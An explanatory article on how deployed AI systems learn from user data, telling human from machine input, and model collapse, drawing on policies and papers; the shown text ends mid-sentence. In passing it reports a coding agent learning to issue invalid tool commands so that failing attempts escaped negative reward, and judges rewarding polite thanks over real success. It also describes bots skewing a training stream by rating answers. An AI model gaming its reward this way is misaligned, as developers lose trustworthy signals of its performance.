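# Telling human input from machine-generated content in the data a deployed AI learns from

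## What a deployed AI collects for training, and who may have produced it

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts the weights. Companies do most of this training before release, but many continue afterwards with data from the product itself. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists users as a source of training data, along with the public internet and third-party partners.

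A deployed AI's training stream consists of the messages, files, edits, ratings and clicks that it collects and later trains on. The stream is valuable as evidence of what real people ask for and how they react, but some of it comes from programs that operate accounts, AI agents that act for their owners, and other chatbots whose text users paste in. To sort this material, a developer needs provenance, meaning a record or other evidence of who or what produced an item and what happened to it afterwards.

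### From a message to a weight update

For example, a woman uses her personal ChatGPT account to ask for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. The draft doesn't mention the boiler. She points this out in her reply and presses the thumbs-down button.

OpenAI's servers now hold her request, the draft, her complaint and the rating. Whether the conversation can be used for training depends first on her settings. On the Free, Plus and Pro plans, data sharing is on by default unless she switches it off, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around a rating, so her thumbs-down can include everything she pasted into the chat.

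Anthropic lets people on the Free, Pro and Max plans of its chatbot Claude choose whether it may train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). If they agree, Anthropic keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* shows that users still had this choice under the July 2026 policy. The training data includes whole conversations and data from Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless it is copied into the chat.

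By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts or its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model), and Anthropic's consumer terms do not cover business accounts or API use either. This excludes the channel built for programs, but not input from programs that use consumer accounts.

Before training, OpenAI reduces the personal information in its data, and Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* reports that human reviewers also read some conversations. Removing the ID protects the user, but it also removes evidence of who or what produced the data. If an account sent four thousand messages overnight, the company has to act on that, or label the messages with its judgment of their source, before it removes the link to the account.

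OpenAI confirms in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on conversations, but doesn't describe the method. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes how shopping assistants that talk with customers can learn from complaints. A language model reads the customer's next message and classifies it, for example as explicit criticism, plain rejection or a comparison between products. The pipeline discards messages that change the topic. For the rest, the language model adds a short explanation of what went wrong.

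Training then compares two versions of the assistant. The "student" receives only the input the assistant had when it answered. The "teacher" is the same underlying model, with the customer's follow-up and the explanation added to its input. The student generates a reply, and both versions assign probabilities to each successive word, or part of a word, in it. Where the probabilities differ, training moves the student's towards the teacher's. Over many conversations, the assistant's answers become a little more like those it would give if it had the complaint in advance. The missing boiler could enter a chatbot's weights in the same way.

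A rating is simpler to train on, because a developer can turn it directly into a numerical reward. A positive reward makes the output more probable and a negative one less probable. Zhang and colleagues use purchases this way, giving a larger reward the higher the assistant ranked the product that the customer went on to buy. Neither calculation depends on the customer being human, so a script's complaint or purchase would change the weights just as much.

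### Stored logs and online learners

Zhang and colleagues worked from stored logs, and most large chatbots also learn in batches, with months between releases. An online learner is a model that its developer updates from its training stream at short intervals while it is in use. The best-documented examples come from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on prompts, code and editor actions when Privacy Mode is off.

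Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

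0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%. Training towards a higher average reward thus teaches the model to stay silent below that threshold. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an accept rate 28% higher.

The same arithmetic gives a feel for what automated users could do. Imagine that scripts which accept everything supply a tenth of the reactions, spread evenly over the traffic. The measured acceptance rate is then 0.1 + 0.9*p*, where *p* now stands for acceptance by people, and it passes 25% as soon as *p* passes about 17%. The model would learn to show suggestions that programmers turn down five times out of six. (The tenth is invented, and Cursor's real reward is more complicated.)

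By March 2026 the company had extended the method to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the training cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Software in the editor records how users respond, data pipelines convert billions of tokens of interaction into rewards, and the training system computes new weights. The team then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no serious regression. The full cycle takes about five hours. According to notes on a talk from AI Engineer (2026), user signals also inform Cursor's evaluations and harder training problems, so they can influence the weights indirectly too.

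An online learner has to use its data quickly because the standard estimate of how to change the weights holds only for outputs that the current version of the model produced. The data go stale with every update, so the operator has only a few hours to check provenance, and any delay lowers training quality. A developer with five years of stored chats has more time, and can run next year's detector over last year's messages.

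Discarding doubtful items can also backfire. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting those attempts as failures. A filter for machine-made input could create a similar problem wherever the model's behaviour influences which items the filter removes.

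### What enters the stream besides human input

The clearest case is a bot, an automated account or program that sends input without a person directing each interaction. Examples include a script that sends test prompts to a chatbot and a program that gives a thumbs-up to every answer that mentions its owner's product.

A delegated agent also sends input automatically, but it uses a service on behalf of an identifiable person. In July 2026, Anthropic added text to its privacy policy about Claude carrying out longer tasks in third-party apps. If Claude books a table through a restaurant's chatbot, and the restaurant trains on its chats, the log will contain a real customer's request to eat at eight, worded by Claude.

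Users also submit machine-generated text themselves. One user copies ChatGPT's answer into Claude and asks whether it is right. Another drafts a message, has a model fix the grammar, and sends the edited version. The edited message has mixed authorship, and whether it counts as human input depends on how much the model changed, which can range from a comma to everything but the idea.

A deployed AI may also collect its own earlier output. In a chat, this happens when a user pastes in an earlier reply. In a code editor it happens constantly, because an accepted suggestion becomes part of the file. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion model trained on logs from programmers at Tencent Cloud. The system records the code just before and just after the cursor, waits until the programmer moves on, and derives the correct answer from whatever code is now between those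 two markers. The programmer may have typed that code or accepted it from the AI. Over the five months of the project, the AI-generated share of the code in a session rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. Because this is a share of session code rather than of training examples, it gives only a rough idea of how much output may return.

Dong and colleagues filtered their data, but for other purposes. They reduced the weight of edits to which a model assigned very low probability, such as large pasted blocks. This could easily leave fluent machine-written code untouched and might reduce the weight of eccentric human code. They also used a second language model to trim each example to a usable length, so even code that a person typed went through a model before training.

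Machine-generated data can be suitable for training. OpenAI, for example, increasingly trains on synthetic data that it makes with its own models to fill gaps. The company knows where each example came from and decides how many to use. But machine-generated items in the data a deployed AI collects usually have no label showing their origin.

### Sender, author and endorser

Much confusion about "human input" comes from treating three roles as one. The sender sends an item, the author writes it, and the endorser adopts it as their own wish or judgement.

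Suppose Ana wants a refund for a faulty kettle. She asks ChatGPT to draft the complaint, reads and approves the draft, then tells a browser agent from another company to submit it to the shop's support chatbot. The browser agent is the sender, ChatGPT is the author and Ana is the endorser. For the shop's chatbot, the message is good evidence that a customer wants her money back but poor evidence of how customers write, and the typing speed is no evidence about Ana. If she had not read the draft, she would still be endorsing the request for a refund, but hardly each sentence.

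*Echo* relies on the programmer's endorsement of the final code. It treats the programmer as accountable for that code, whoever wrote it, because the code has to work. This approach seems to have worked in practice, as the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. But Dong and colleagues were improving several parts of the pipeline over the same months, so the result does not isolate the effect of the AI-written portion. They also concede that final code can be a quick hack that the programmer meant to replace. Endorsement is even weaker in ordinary chat, where nothing forces users to check the text before sending it.

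The origin of input matters because training uses it as evidence of what people want and how they write. OpenAI says it uses the data partly because it helps the company understand user needs and preferences. A bot's ratings may reflect only its operator's interests, and they can outnumber everyone else's. Text from a model mostly repeats patterns from that model's training, and training several generations of models on such text can cause model collapse, in which the models lose rare content and then accuracy. Still, the shop would lose useful information if it threw away Ana's complaint. A sensible developer might learn from her request and ignore her prose style, but only if the log keeps the roles apart.

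### Error rates

Any test that sorts machine-made items from human ones will miss some machine-made items and wrongly flag some human ones. The true-positive rate is the share of machine-made items that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human items that it flags. The base rate is the share of items in the untested stream that are machine-made.

If machines wrote 100 of the 1,000 messages in a stream and people wrote the other 900, the base rate of machine-written messages is 10%. A test that flags 90 of the machine-written messages and 9 of the human ones has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Those two rates describe how the test performs on a given kind of material, while the base rate is a property of the stream. An operator usually has to estimate the base rate, even though how far any single flag can be trusted depends on it.

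All three figures also depend on whether the test looks for machine authors or machine senders. If Ana had pasted the complaint ChatGPT wrote into the shop's chat window herself, a perfect text detector would flag the message, but a perfect bot detector would let it through because Ana sent it. The same stream can therefore have very different base rates for machine authors and machine senders.

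## Model collapse: what repeated training on model output does, and when it does not happen

A developer who cannot tell which items in a training stream came from machines could train on all of them. The harm depends on how much human data keeps arriving, whether the developer keeps the old data, and who selected the machine-made items. Most of the evidence comes from models much simpler than a chatbot, or from web text and images in which researchers set the share of human data. This evidence applies only partly to data from chat logs and code editors.

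### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The normal distribution, or Gaussian, is the bell curve. Its mean μ and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean) describe it completely. It can serve as a tiny generative model. To train it, we estimate μ and σ² from data, and then we generate new data by drawing random values from the fitted curve.

Draw *n* values from the original curve. The maximum-likelihood fit is the curve under which those values are most probable. Its mean is the sample average *m*, and its variance is the average of (*xᵢ* − *m*)² over the sample. That variance tends to come out slightly too small, because *m* sits in the middle of the sample, closer to the values than μ does. In exact terms,

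average of (*xᵢ* − *m*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − μ)² − (*m* − μ)².

The first term on the right has an expected value of σ², and the second has one of σ²/*n*, the variance of an average of *n* independent values. The expected variance of the fit is therefore σ²(1 − 1/*n*).

Now throw the original values away, draw *n* new ones from the fitted curve and fit again. The same calculation applies to the new curve, so every generation multiplies the expected variance by the same factor. After *t* generations it is

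(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ × σ².

With 100 samples and 100 generations, this leaves 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original variance. Nobody has made a mistake along the way.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the variance in each individual run still goes to zero. This happens because the errors multiply. If a quantity rises or falls by 50% each round with equal probability, its expected value never changes, but one rise and one fall leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of it. Most runs shrink, while a few very large ones keep the average constant. For the same reason, the 37% above overstates what a typical run keeps. With the maximum-likelihood fit, the median run keeps only about 13% of its variance.

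Suresh and colleagues showed that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per generation. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance takes a million generations to fall to 37% of its initial value.

Rare items disappear much sooner. Suresh and colleagues also studied a model that consists only of word frequencies. If a word is missing from one generation's sample, its estimated probability becomes zero, and it cannot reappear in later generations. By their formula, a word that occurred once in the original corpus has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, while a word that occurred 100 times almost certainly survives, a difference that would barely show in an average over the whole corpus.

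### The same loop with a language model

Most later work on model collapse builds on or disputes *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about the rare parts of its data, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less.

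They trace both to three kinds of error that build up over generations. Statistical approximation error, which shrinks the bell curve, comes from finite samples and disappears only as the sample size approaches infinity. Functional expressivity error arises when the model cannot represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to fit two separate peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, for example the choice of training objective.

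For their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125M, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, and wikitext2, a text dataset. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the same uncertainty as the model's predictions, so lower is better. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

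They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, and the next generation trained on it. When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When they mixed in a random 10% of it at every generation, performance fell only slightly. (The paper does not reconcile the starting value of 20 with the earlier 34, so the rise is more informative than the level.)

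The samples are worse than one would expect from the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the initial model produced a muddled paragraph on revival architecture, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the initial model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. The generated text also contained many repeated phrases. To rule these out as the cause of the collapse, the researchers penalised repetition, and perplexity then doubled compared with the original.

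Two features of the experiment's design probably made the result more severe than it would be in a real product. The team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations, so the text lost variety before any retraining began. The worst result came when the team discarded all the original text, which few developers would do.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the old data. They started with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* features. The real labels contain random noise with variance σ². They fitted a first model to *T* examples, used it to generate new labels with fresh noise, and trained a second model on those labels. They then used the second model to generate labels for a third in the same way.

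If each generation's labels replace the previous ones, the test error after *t* generations is

σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *t*.

Dohmatob and colleagues had proved this earlier. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that if each generation adds its labels to all the earlier data, the error is instead

σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times its initial value under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation. The batch from generation *i* makes up 1/*i* of the data when it is added, so its noise moves the fit only 1/*i* as much and adds only 1/*i*² as much to the squared error.

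Part of the advantage comes from having more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this with a dataset that grows just as fast but consists entirely of the latest model's output. The error then grows with the logarithm of *t*, reaching roughly 5 times its initial size after 100 generations. This is far less than 100 times, but the error still has no upper limit. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, which strengthens several of these proofs, Ott (2025) likewise concludes that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or the old data are kept.

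Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When model output replaced the original stories in the training data, test error rose at every model size. It rose faster when the models generated text at a low temperature, a setting that favours probable words. This supports the suspicion about beam search. When model output accumulated alongside the original stories, test error stayed level or fell.

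GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. A fixed reference set protected the models, regardless of who wrote it. A developer's archive could do the same even if some of it came from machines, although it would also preserve any flaws in that part.

Accumulation worked less well for a small image generator trained on 200,000 photographs of faces. Its error kept rising slowly. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a bounded or much slower rise in error as a success, but someone who cares about rare content would call the loss of these details early collapse.

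Even when a model's error stays bounded, training on synthetic data can make the model worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulating synthetic data gave a poorer final model than training on real data alone. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), by Barzilai and Shamir, proves that models fitted by maximum likelihood to accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the real share shrinks towards zero, provided that standard statistical assumptions hold and the samples are large enough. It also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. It is not obvious whether large neural networks satisfy the assumptions.

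A company that adds each year's chats to its archive is close to the accumulating case. An online learner is closer to the replacement case, because its data go stale with every update, as they do for Cursor's coding agent. But each of the learner's batches also contains new reactions from people. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the effect of fresh real data for later work.

### How much harm a small share can do

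Even a single round of training on mixed data might do damage. According to Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Dohmatob and colleagues found in *Strong Model Collapse* that even small proportions of synthetic data can harm performance.

Suppose a model has to learn the average of some human quantity, and 1% of its data comes from a machine whose average is off by one standard deviation, σ. The contamination shifts the estimate by 0.01σ, which is a squared error of σ²/10,000. Random sampling produces the same expected squared error with 10,000 clean examples. With fewer examples, sampling error is larger and the contamination matters less. With far more, collecting additional data barely helps, because it reduces only the sampling error and not the shift. A 1% share of machine data is therefore a bigger problem for a company with billions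 of messages than for a laboratory with a few thousand.

The largest experiment here suggests the opposite for one kind of text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared web pages with two kinds of synthetic text. For "rephrased" text, a model rewrote existing web pages in a clearer style or as questions and answers. For "textbook" text, a model wrote new chapters from keywords or outlines.

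Models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same test loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with larger amounts of data. Training on rephrased text alone brought no such speed-up but showed no sign of collapse. Models trained only on textbook text did notably worse than those trained only on web text. Models trained on a mixture with one-third textbook text overtook the web-only models after about 20 billion tokens, while those trained on two-thirds textbook text continued to do worse. Kang and colleagues consider the textbook results consistent with the predictions of model collapse.

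The offset in the calculation above suggests why rephrased web pages and textbook chapters written from keywords differ. A rephrased page keeps what a person wrote about, so it may be close to the original where it matters. A chapter written from keywords depends much more on what the generating model already contains. The comparison also favours rewriting, because the web pages were unfiltered and rewriting may have cleaned them up.

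These findings offer a useful analogy for a training stream, but only an analogy. A message whose grammar a chatbot has corrected resembles rephrased text, while a bot's invented questions are more like the textbooks. Kang and colleagues chose the proportions, and found that the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%, whereas a deployed AI receives whatever mix arrives. They also ran only one round, so their results cannot rule out damage that builds up when each new model trains on the previous one's output.

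### Fresh human data in every round

In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) studied a training loop more like that of a deployed product. In each round, the developer adds new human data and new output from the current model to everything collected so far, then trains the next model on the total. The fraction of new data that is human, α, is the same in every round.

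In ordinary training on clean data, the error falls in proportion to 1/*n*ᵖ as the number of examples *n* grows, where a larger *p* means faster learning. Their theorem shows that the model in the contaminated loop still converges to the human distribution. Its error after *t* rounds falls at least as fast as 1/*t*ᵖ or 1/*t*ᵅ, whichever is slower, apart from a logarithmic factor when *p* and α are equal.

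A rough argument shows where α comes from. Suppose the error falls as 1/*t*ᵃ, with *a* below 1. The average error of all the earlier models is then about 1/(1 − *a*) times the current one. Their mistakes stay in the archive, where synthetic data make up a share 1 − α and pass on that average error. Only the human data, which add no systematic error, dilute it. For the error to keep falling at the same rate, (1 − α)/(1 − *a*) must equal 1, so *a* = α.

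Convergence at this rate can be very slow. For a method with *p* = 0.5, halving the error takes about four times as many rounds if at least half the new data are human. If only 10% are human, the exponent drops to 0.1, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as many rounds. The theorem only guarantees that the error falls at least this fast, but the rates measured in simulations of 2,000 rounds broadly matched it.

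Wang and colleagues also tried the loop on a language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text. Without human data, the variety of its output fell almost to nothing, but with 10% human data its output stayed varied and its predictions on unseen text kept improving. This fits the small loss that Shumailov and colleagues saw with 10% of the original text, and is more encouraging because new human text can teach a model something new. But Wang and colleagues point out that training by likelihood or cross-entropy, which is how language models normally learn, does not directly meet the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem does not cover this experiment.

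An even smaller amount of real data can prevent collapse in some models. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. They found that adding a single outside data point at every round can be enough, no matter how much data the model generates.

A simple example is a model of a coin with one parameter, the probability of heads. In each round, the model generates *M* tosses and is refitted to them plus one toss of a real, fair coin. Without the real toss, the estimate drifts randomly until it reaches 0% or 100% and stays there, because a model fitted only to heads generates only heads. The real toss pulls the estimate back towards 50% by an amount of the order of 1/*M*, and the variance of the random drift in each round is also of the order of 1/*M*. Over *M*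 rounds, both add up to sizeable amounts, so a larger *M* slows both the drift and the pull without making the drift dominate.

A model can avoid collapse in this sense and still be useless. For the fair coin, Jangjoo and colleagues' formula for long-run behaviour gives every estimate between 0% and 100% the same probability, so the model never gets stuck but is no guide to the coin. With 100 real tosses per round, the estimate is typically off by about 3.5 percentage points, whether the model adds a hundred thousand generated tosses or ten million. Accuracy therefore depends on the number of real items per round when each round's data replace the last, whereas in the accumulating loop of Wang and colleagues, the pace depends on the share of real items.

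The result also varies with the model. Jangjoo and colleagues found that a prior, a built-in preference for certain parameter values, prevents collapse in some cases but fails in others where an outside data point prevents it. They caution that modern neural networks have so many parameters that they operate in a very different regime.

Models that train on each other's output still need outside data. In simulations for *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), errors grew steadily with the number of rounds in models that learned only from one another. A data stream in which several companies' chatbots learn from each other's text would have the same weakness if people added nothing to it.

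### Training on output that a verifier has accepted

Before training on model output, developers usually have a person or another model check it and discard what fails. Yi and colleagues call this checker a verifier, and found that using one can make training on model output improve a model for a while instead of degrading it.

The verifier supplies information from outside the loop. In the regression model, it has an approximate value for the right answer and accepts any example close enough to that value. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's value is 11, and it accepts anything from 8 to 14. A model trained on very little data starts with an estimate of 6. The verifier rejects the lowest values this model generates, so the next model's estimate is higher, and the estimates keep moving closer to 10 for several rounds.

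The estimate then overshoots. When it reaches 10, the model generates values spread evenly around 10, and the verifier rejects those below 8 or above 14. Because 8 is closer to 10 than 14 is, the verifier rejects more low values than high ones. The accepted values therefore average more than 10, and the estimate keeps rising until it reaches 11, where the verifier cuts both sides equally. Yi and colleagues proved that, in general, the model converges in the long run to the centre of the verifier's beliefs. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not the value it converges to.

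In the first round of retraining, a large set of verified examples reduces the random error in the estimate, but the verifier's filtering may add bias. Retraining helps if that bias is small compared with the model's initial error. It is therefore most useful for a poor model and becomes riskier as the model's accuracy approaches the verifier's.

Yi and colleagues showed the early gain with an image generator first trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own filtered output, it produced clear digits that looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 images. Without the filter, the digits degraded badly. Experiments with a small language model that writes summaries also agreed with the theory.

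Users of a deployed AI act as verifiers whenever they accept a suggestion or keep a draft. The programmers in *Echo* did this when they left the AI's code in their files. Users' choices add human information to text that no human wrote, but the model will also learn their shared habits, including accepting code that looks right. Yi and colleagues cite related work by Ferbach and colleagues, in which selecting output by a reward eventually destroys diversity, leaving only the highest-rated kinds of output.

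Bots can also act as verifiers. A script that approves every answer adds no information, while one that approves only answers mentioning its owner's product biases the selection in the owner's favor. When a deployed model judges its own output, its verdicts may contain no information from outside the training loop.

### A stream that is only partly human

Total collapse, as in the bell-curve example, is unlikely as long as people keep using the product. New customers write to a shop's support chatbot every day, and even 10% fresh human text kept a small language model stable for 50 rounds. The more realistic dangers, on which the theory is least reliable, are slow learning, the loss of rare content and a gradual drift towards whatever the machines contributing to the data have in common.

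The operator does not know α. If it believes that half the new data are human and the true figure is 10%, it will expect steady progress and get almost none. The human share also varies within the stream. For example, people might write 90% of all messages but only 5% of those in Welsh, because a translation company's software sends the other 95%. The overall share is then high, but the model has very little human text from which to learn Welsh. Model collapse removes rare content first, and here that content also has the least human text to protect it.

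The human distribution also changes over time. Wang and colleagues allow for human data that start out biased, but the model reaches the truth only if that bias shrinks over time. Customers' questions change with every new product. Keeping messages from three years ago is a good safeguard against collapse, but it makes the model somewhat less accurate about what customers want today. People may also change how they write because they use the model, in which case even perfectly labelled human text is not independent of it.

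Items also don't divide neatly into human and synthetic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out text that people and AI systems write together, as well as the selection and editing of model output before it returns to the training data. Support chats contain plenty of both. For example, Ana's complaint about her kettle is her own request in ChatGPT's words, and choosing a value for α doesn't settle whether to count it as human or synthetic.

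The most serious mismatch is in the source of the machine-made items. In the reassuring theorem, all the synthetic data come from the learner itself, so their quality rises as the learner improves, and its mistakes gradually disappear. But a promotional bot keeps sending the same message however much the learner improves.

Suppose that 60% of the new data in each round is the learner's own output, 30% comes from people and 10% comes from that bot. In the theory, the bot's messages count as "real" data because, like the human ones, they come from outside the loop. The real data are therefore 75% human and 25% bot. Wang and colleagues show that with a fixed bias of this kind the model converges to the biased distribution, so the bot ends up with a quarter of the influence even though it sends only a tenth of the data.

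In this example, removing the model's own output from the data would speed up training, but the model would still end up imitating the bot a quarter of the time. Only removing the bot's text would change that. An operator with a limited budget might therefore care more about persistent outside sources than about the model's own output, even though the data contains six times as much of the model's output as the bot's. This holds only while the model's output returns as an unselected sample. If users or scripts choose which parts come back, they become verifiers, and their preferences begin to steer the model.

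A filter can introduce a fixed bias. If it misclassifies terse or oddly spelled human messages as machine text in every round, the remaining human data permanently lack those messages, and the model converges to a population in which nobody writes that way. Random errors of the same size would do much less damage, because they would remove some human messages of every kind and leave the mixture intact.

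## Feedback loops between a deployed model and the data it learns from

Before a model's output returns to its training data, it usually passes through users, who approve it, pick up its phrases or paste it into another chat. As a result, the next version can learn to repeat failed work, be trained on the earlier model's habits as if they were human input, or acquire a trait that nobody can see in the text.

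### Training on work that someone approved

A developer that wants a model to learn from its own successful work has to decide which work succeeded. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, preprint, November 2026) compared several ways of deciding this in 127 simulated runs, some covering a year of daily work.

The learner was Qwen3, a small open model from Alibaba, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day the model received 30 shopping requests and had up to 15 steps to buy something for each. A simulated customer reacted, and a "judge" chose which attempts to keep. Overnight, the adapter trained to reproduce those attempts, along with recent ones from earlier nights. Regular exams on 50 separate tasks scored the model from 0 to 100.

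Before any training, the model scored about 13. When the judge knew the true outcome, which few real products can offer, the score rose to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 after a week and then dropped to 27 by day 14. Adding the customer's reaction to what the model saw didn't help, and the score in these runs fell from 45 to 23. Kongsilp ran five more runs of this kind for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, with three at zero. Changing the adapter's design didn't prevent the decline.

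The model learned little beyond completing a purchase. It did so on 19% of exam tasks before training and on 99% after two weeks of training scored by the true outcome, but the quality of its choices hardly changed. In the runs that collapsed, the model had mostly stopped buying anything.

A simple calculation shows how such a decline can feed on itself. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, failures make up 14% of what it learns from. If its success rate drops to 20%, the same judge lets through equal numbers of successes and failures, so half the lessons are now wrong. (These rates are invented, and they don't explain what starts the decline.)

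Kongsilp also tried a separate judge, a second small model that received the customer's words but not the attempt, and that was frozen so the learner couldn't alter it. With customers who reacted more like people, one version scored politeness as approval. In one case, a shopper asked for loafers under $60, the model bought nothing, and the judge gave full marks because the shopper thanked the model warmly for trying before leaving. Three of the five runs learned from such thanks on the first night, fell almost to zero the next day and never recovered.

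A stricter version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. It kept four of five runs between 53 and 60 for two weeks. But it accepted only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp has no explanation for this yet.

Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among a run's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. Much of this correlation comes from differences between the judges. It is −0.61 without the runs judged by the true outcome, and weak among self-judged runs alone. Kongsilp points out that the correlation is also partly circular, because a model that has stopped buying can supply only failures.

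The first night is better evidence because all the runs start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs in WebShop with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never accepted a lesson.

Some customers can't tell whether the work succeeded. Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the result is stored in a database the customer never sees. The strict judge correctly recognized the customers' thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Training only on true successes also lowered the rate, to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of those conversations came from airline tasks and the model got worse at other tasks.

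Tracking provenance would not have prevented any of this, because the developer already knew that its own model had produced every attempt. The developer lacked an endorser who knew whether the work was done. If Ana's browser agent thanks the shop's chatbot before anyone has checked that the refund arrived, the shop gets the same kind of false approval. The τ²-bench result may apply most directly to delegated agents, because a model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the customers.

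Whether a large chatbot with human users would decay in this way is much less certain, because all the users were simulated and larger models may judge their own work better. In WebShop, part of the gap may also come from second attempts and an extra form of training on them, which were used with every judge except the true outcome.

### Model output that returns through people

People can return a model's output to its training data without copying anything. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for this in podcasts because speakers in unscripted conversations can't paste in answers from ChatGPT. A later version covers episodes up to April 2026.

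The team first had GPT models edit human texts to find out which words the models preferred. "Delve" ranked at or near the top. For each word, the researchers then estimated how often people would have used it if ChatGPT had never been released. They based the estimate on a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same trend before the release in November 2022.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in 44% more episodes than expected 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that the GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The increase in "delve" was smaller in a general sample of podcasts, at 9%, and absent in sports podcasts. Use of "delve" later fell below the expected level, after the word became known as a sign of AI writing and newer GPT models largely stopped using it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained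 more common.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether a chatbot alone can change the words people use. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The experiment can't show how long the effect lasts, because each participant attended only one session.

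Opinions might spread in the same way as the fashion for "meticulous", and could do more harm. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people and one AI who all try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which forms its estimate from what people believe. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice.

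Whether this matters depends on how much each side trusts the other. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. If there are *N* − 1 people, one unit of confidence at the AI becomes λ₂ units for each of them. They all report back, and the AI receives

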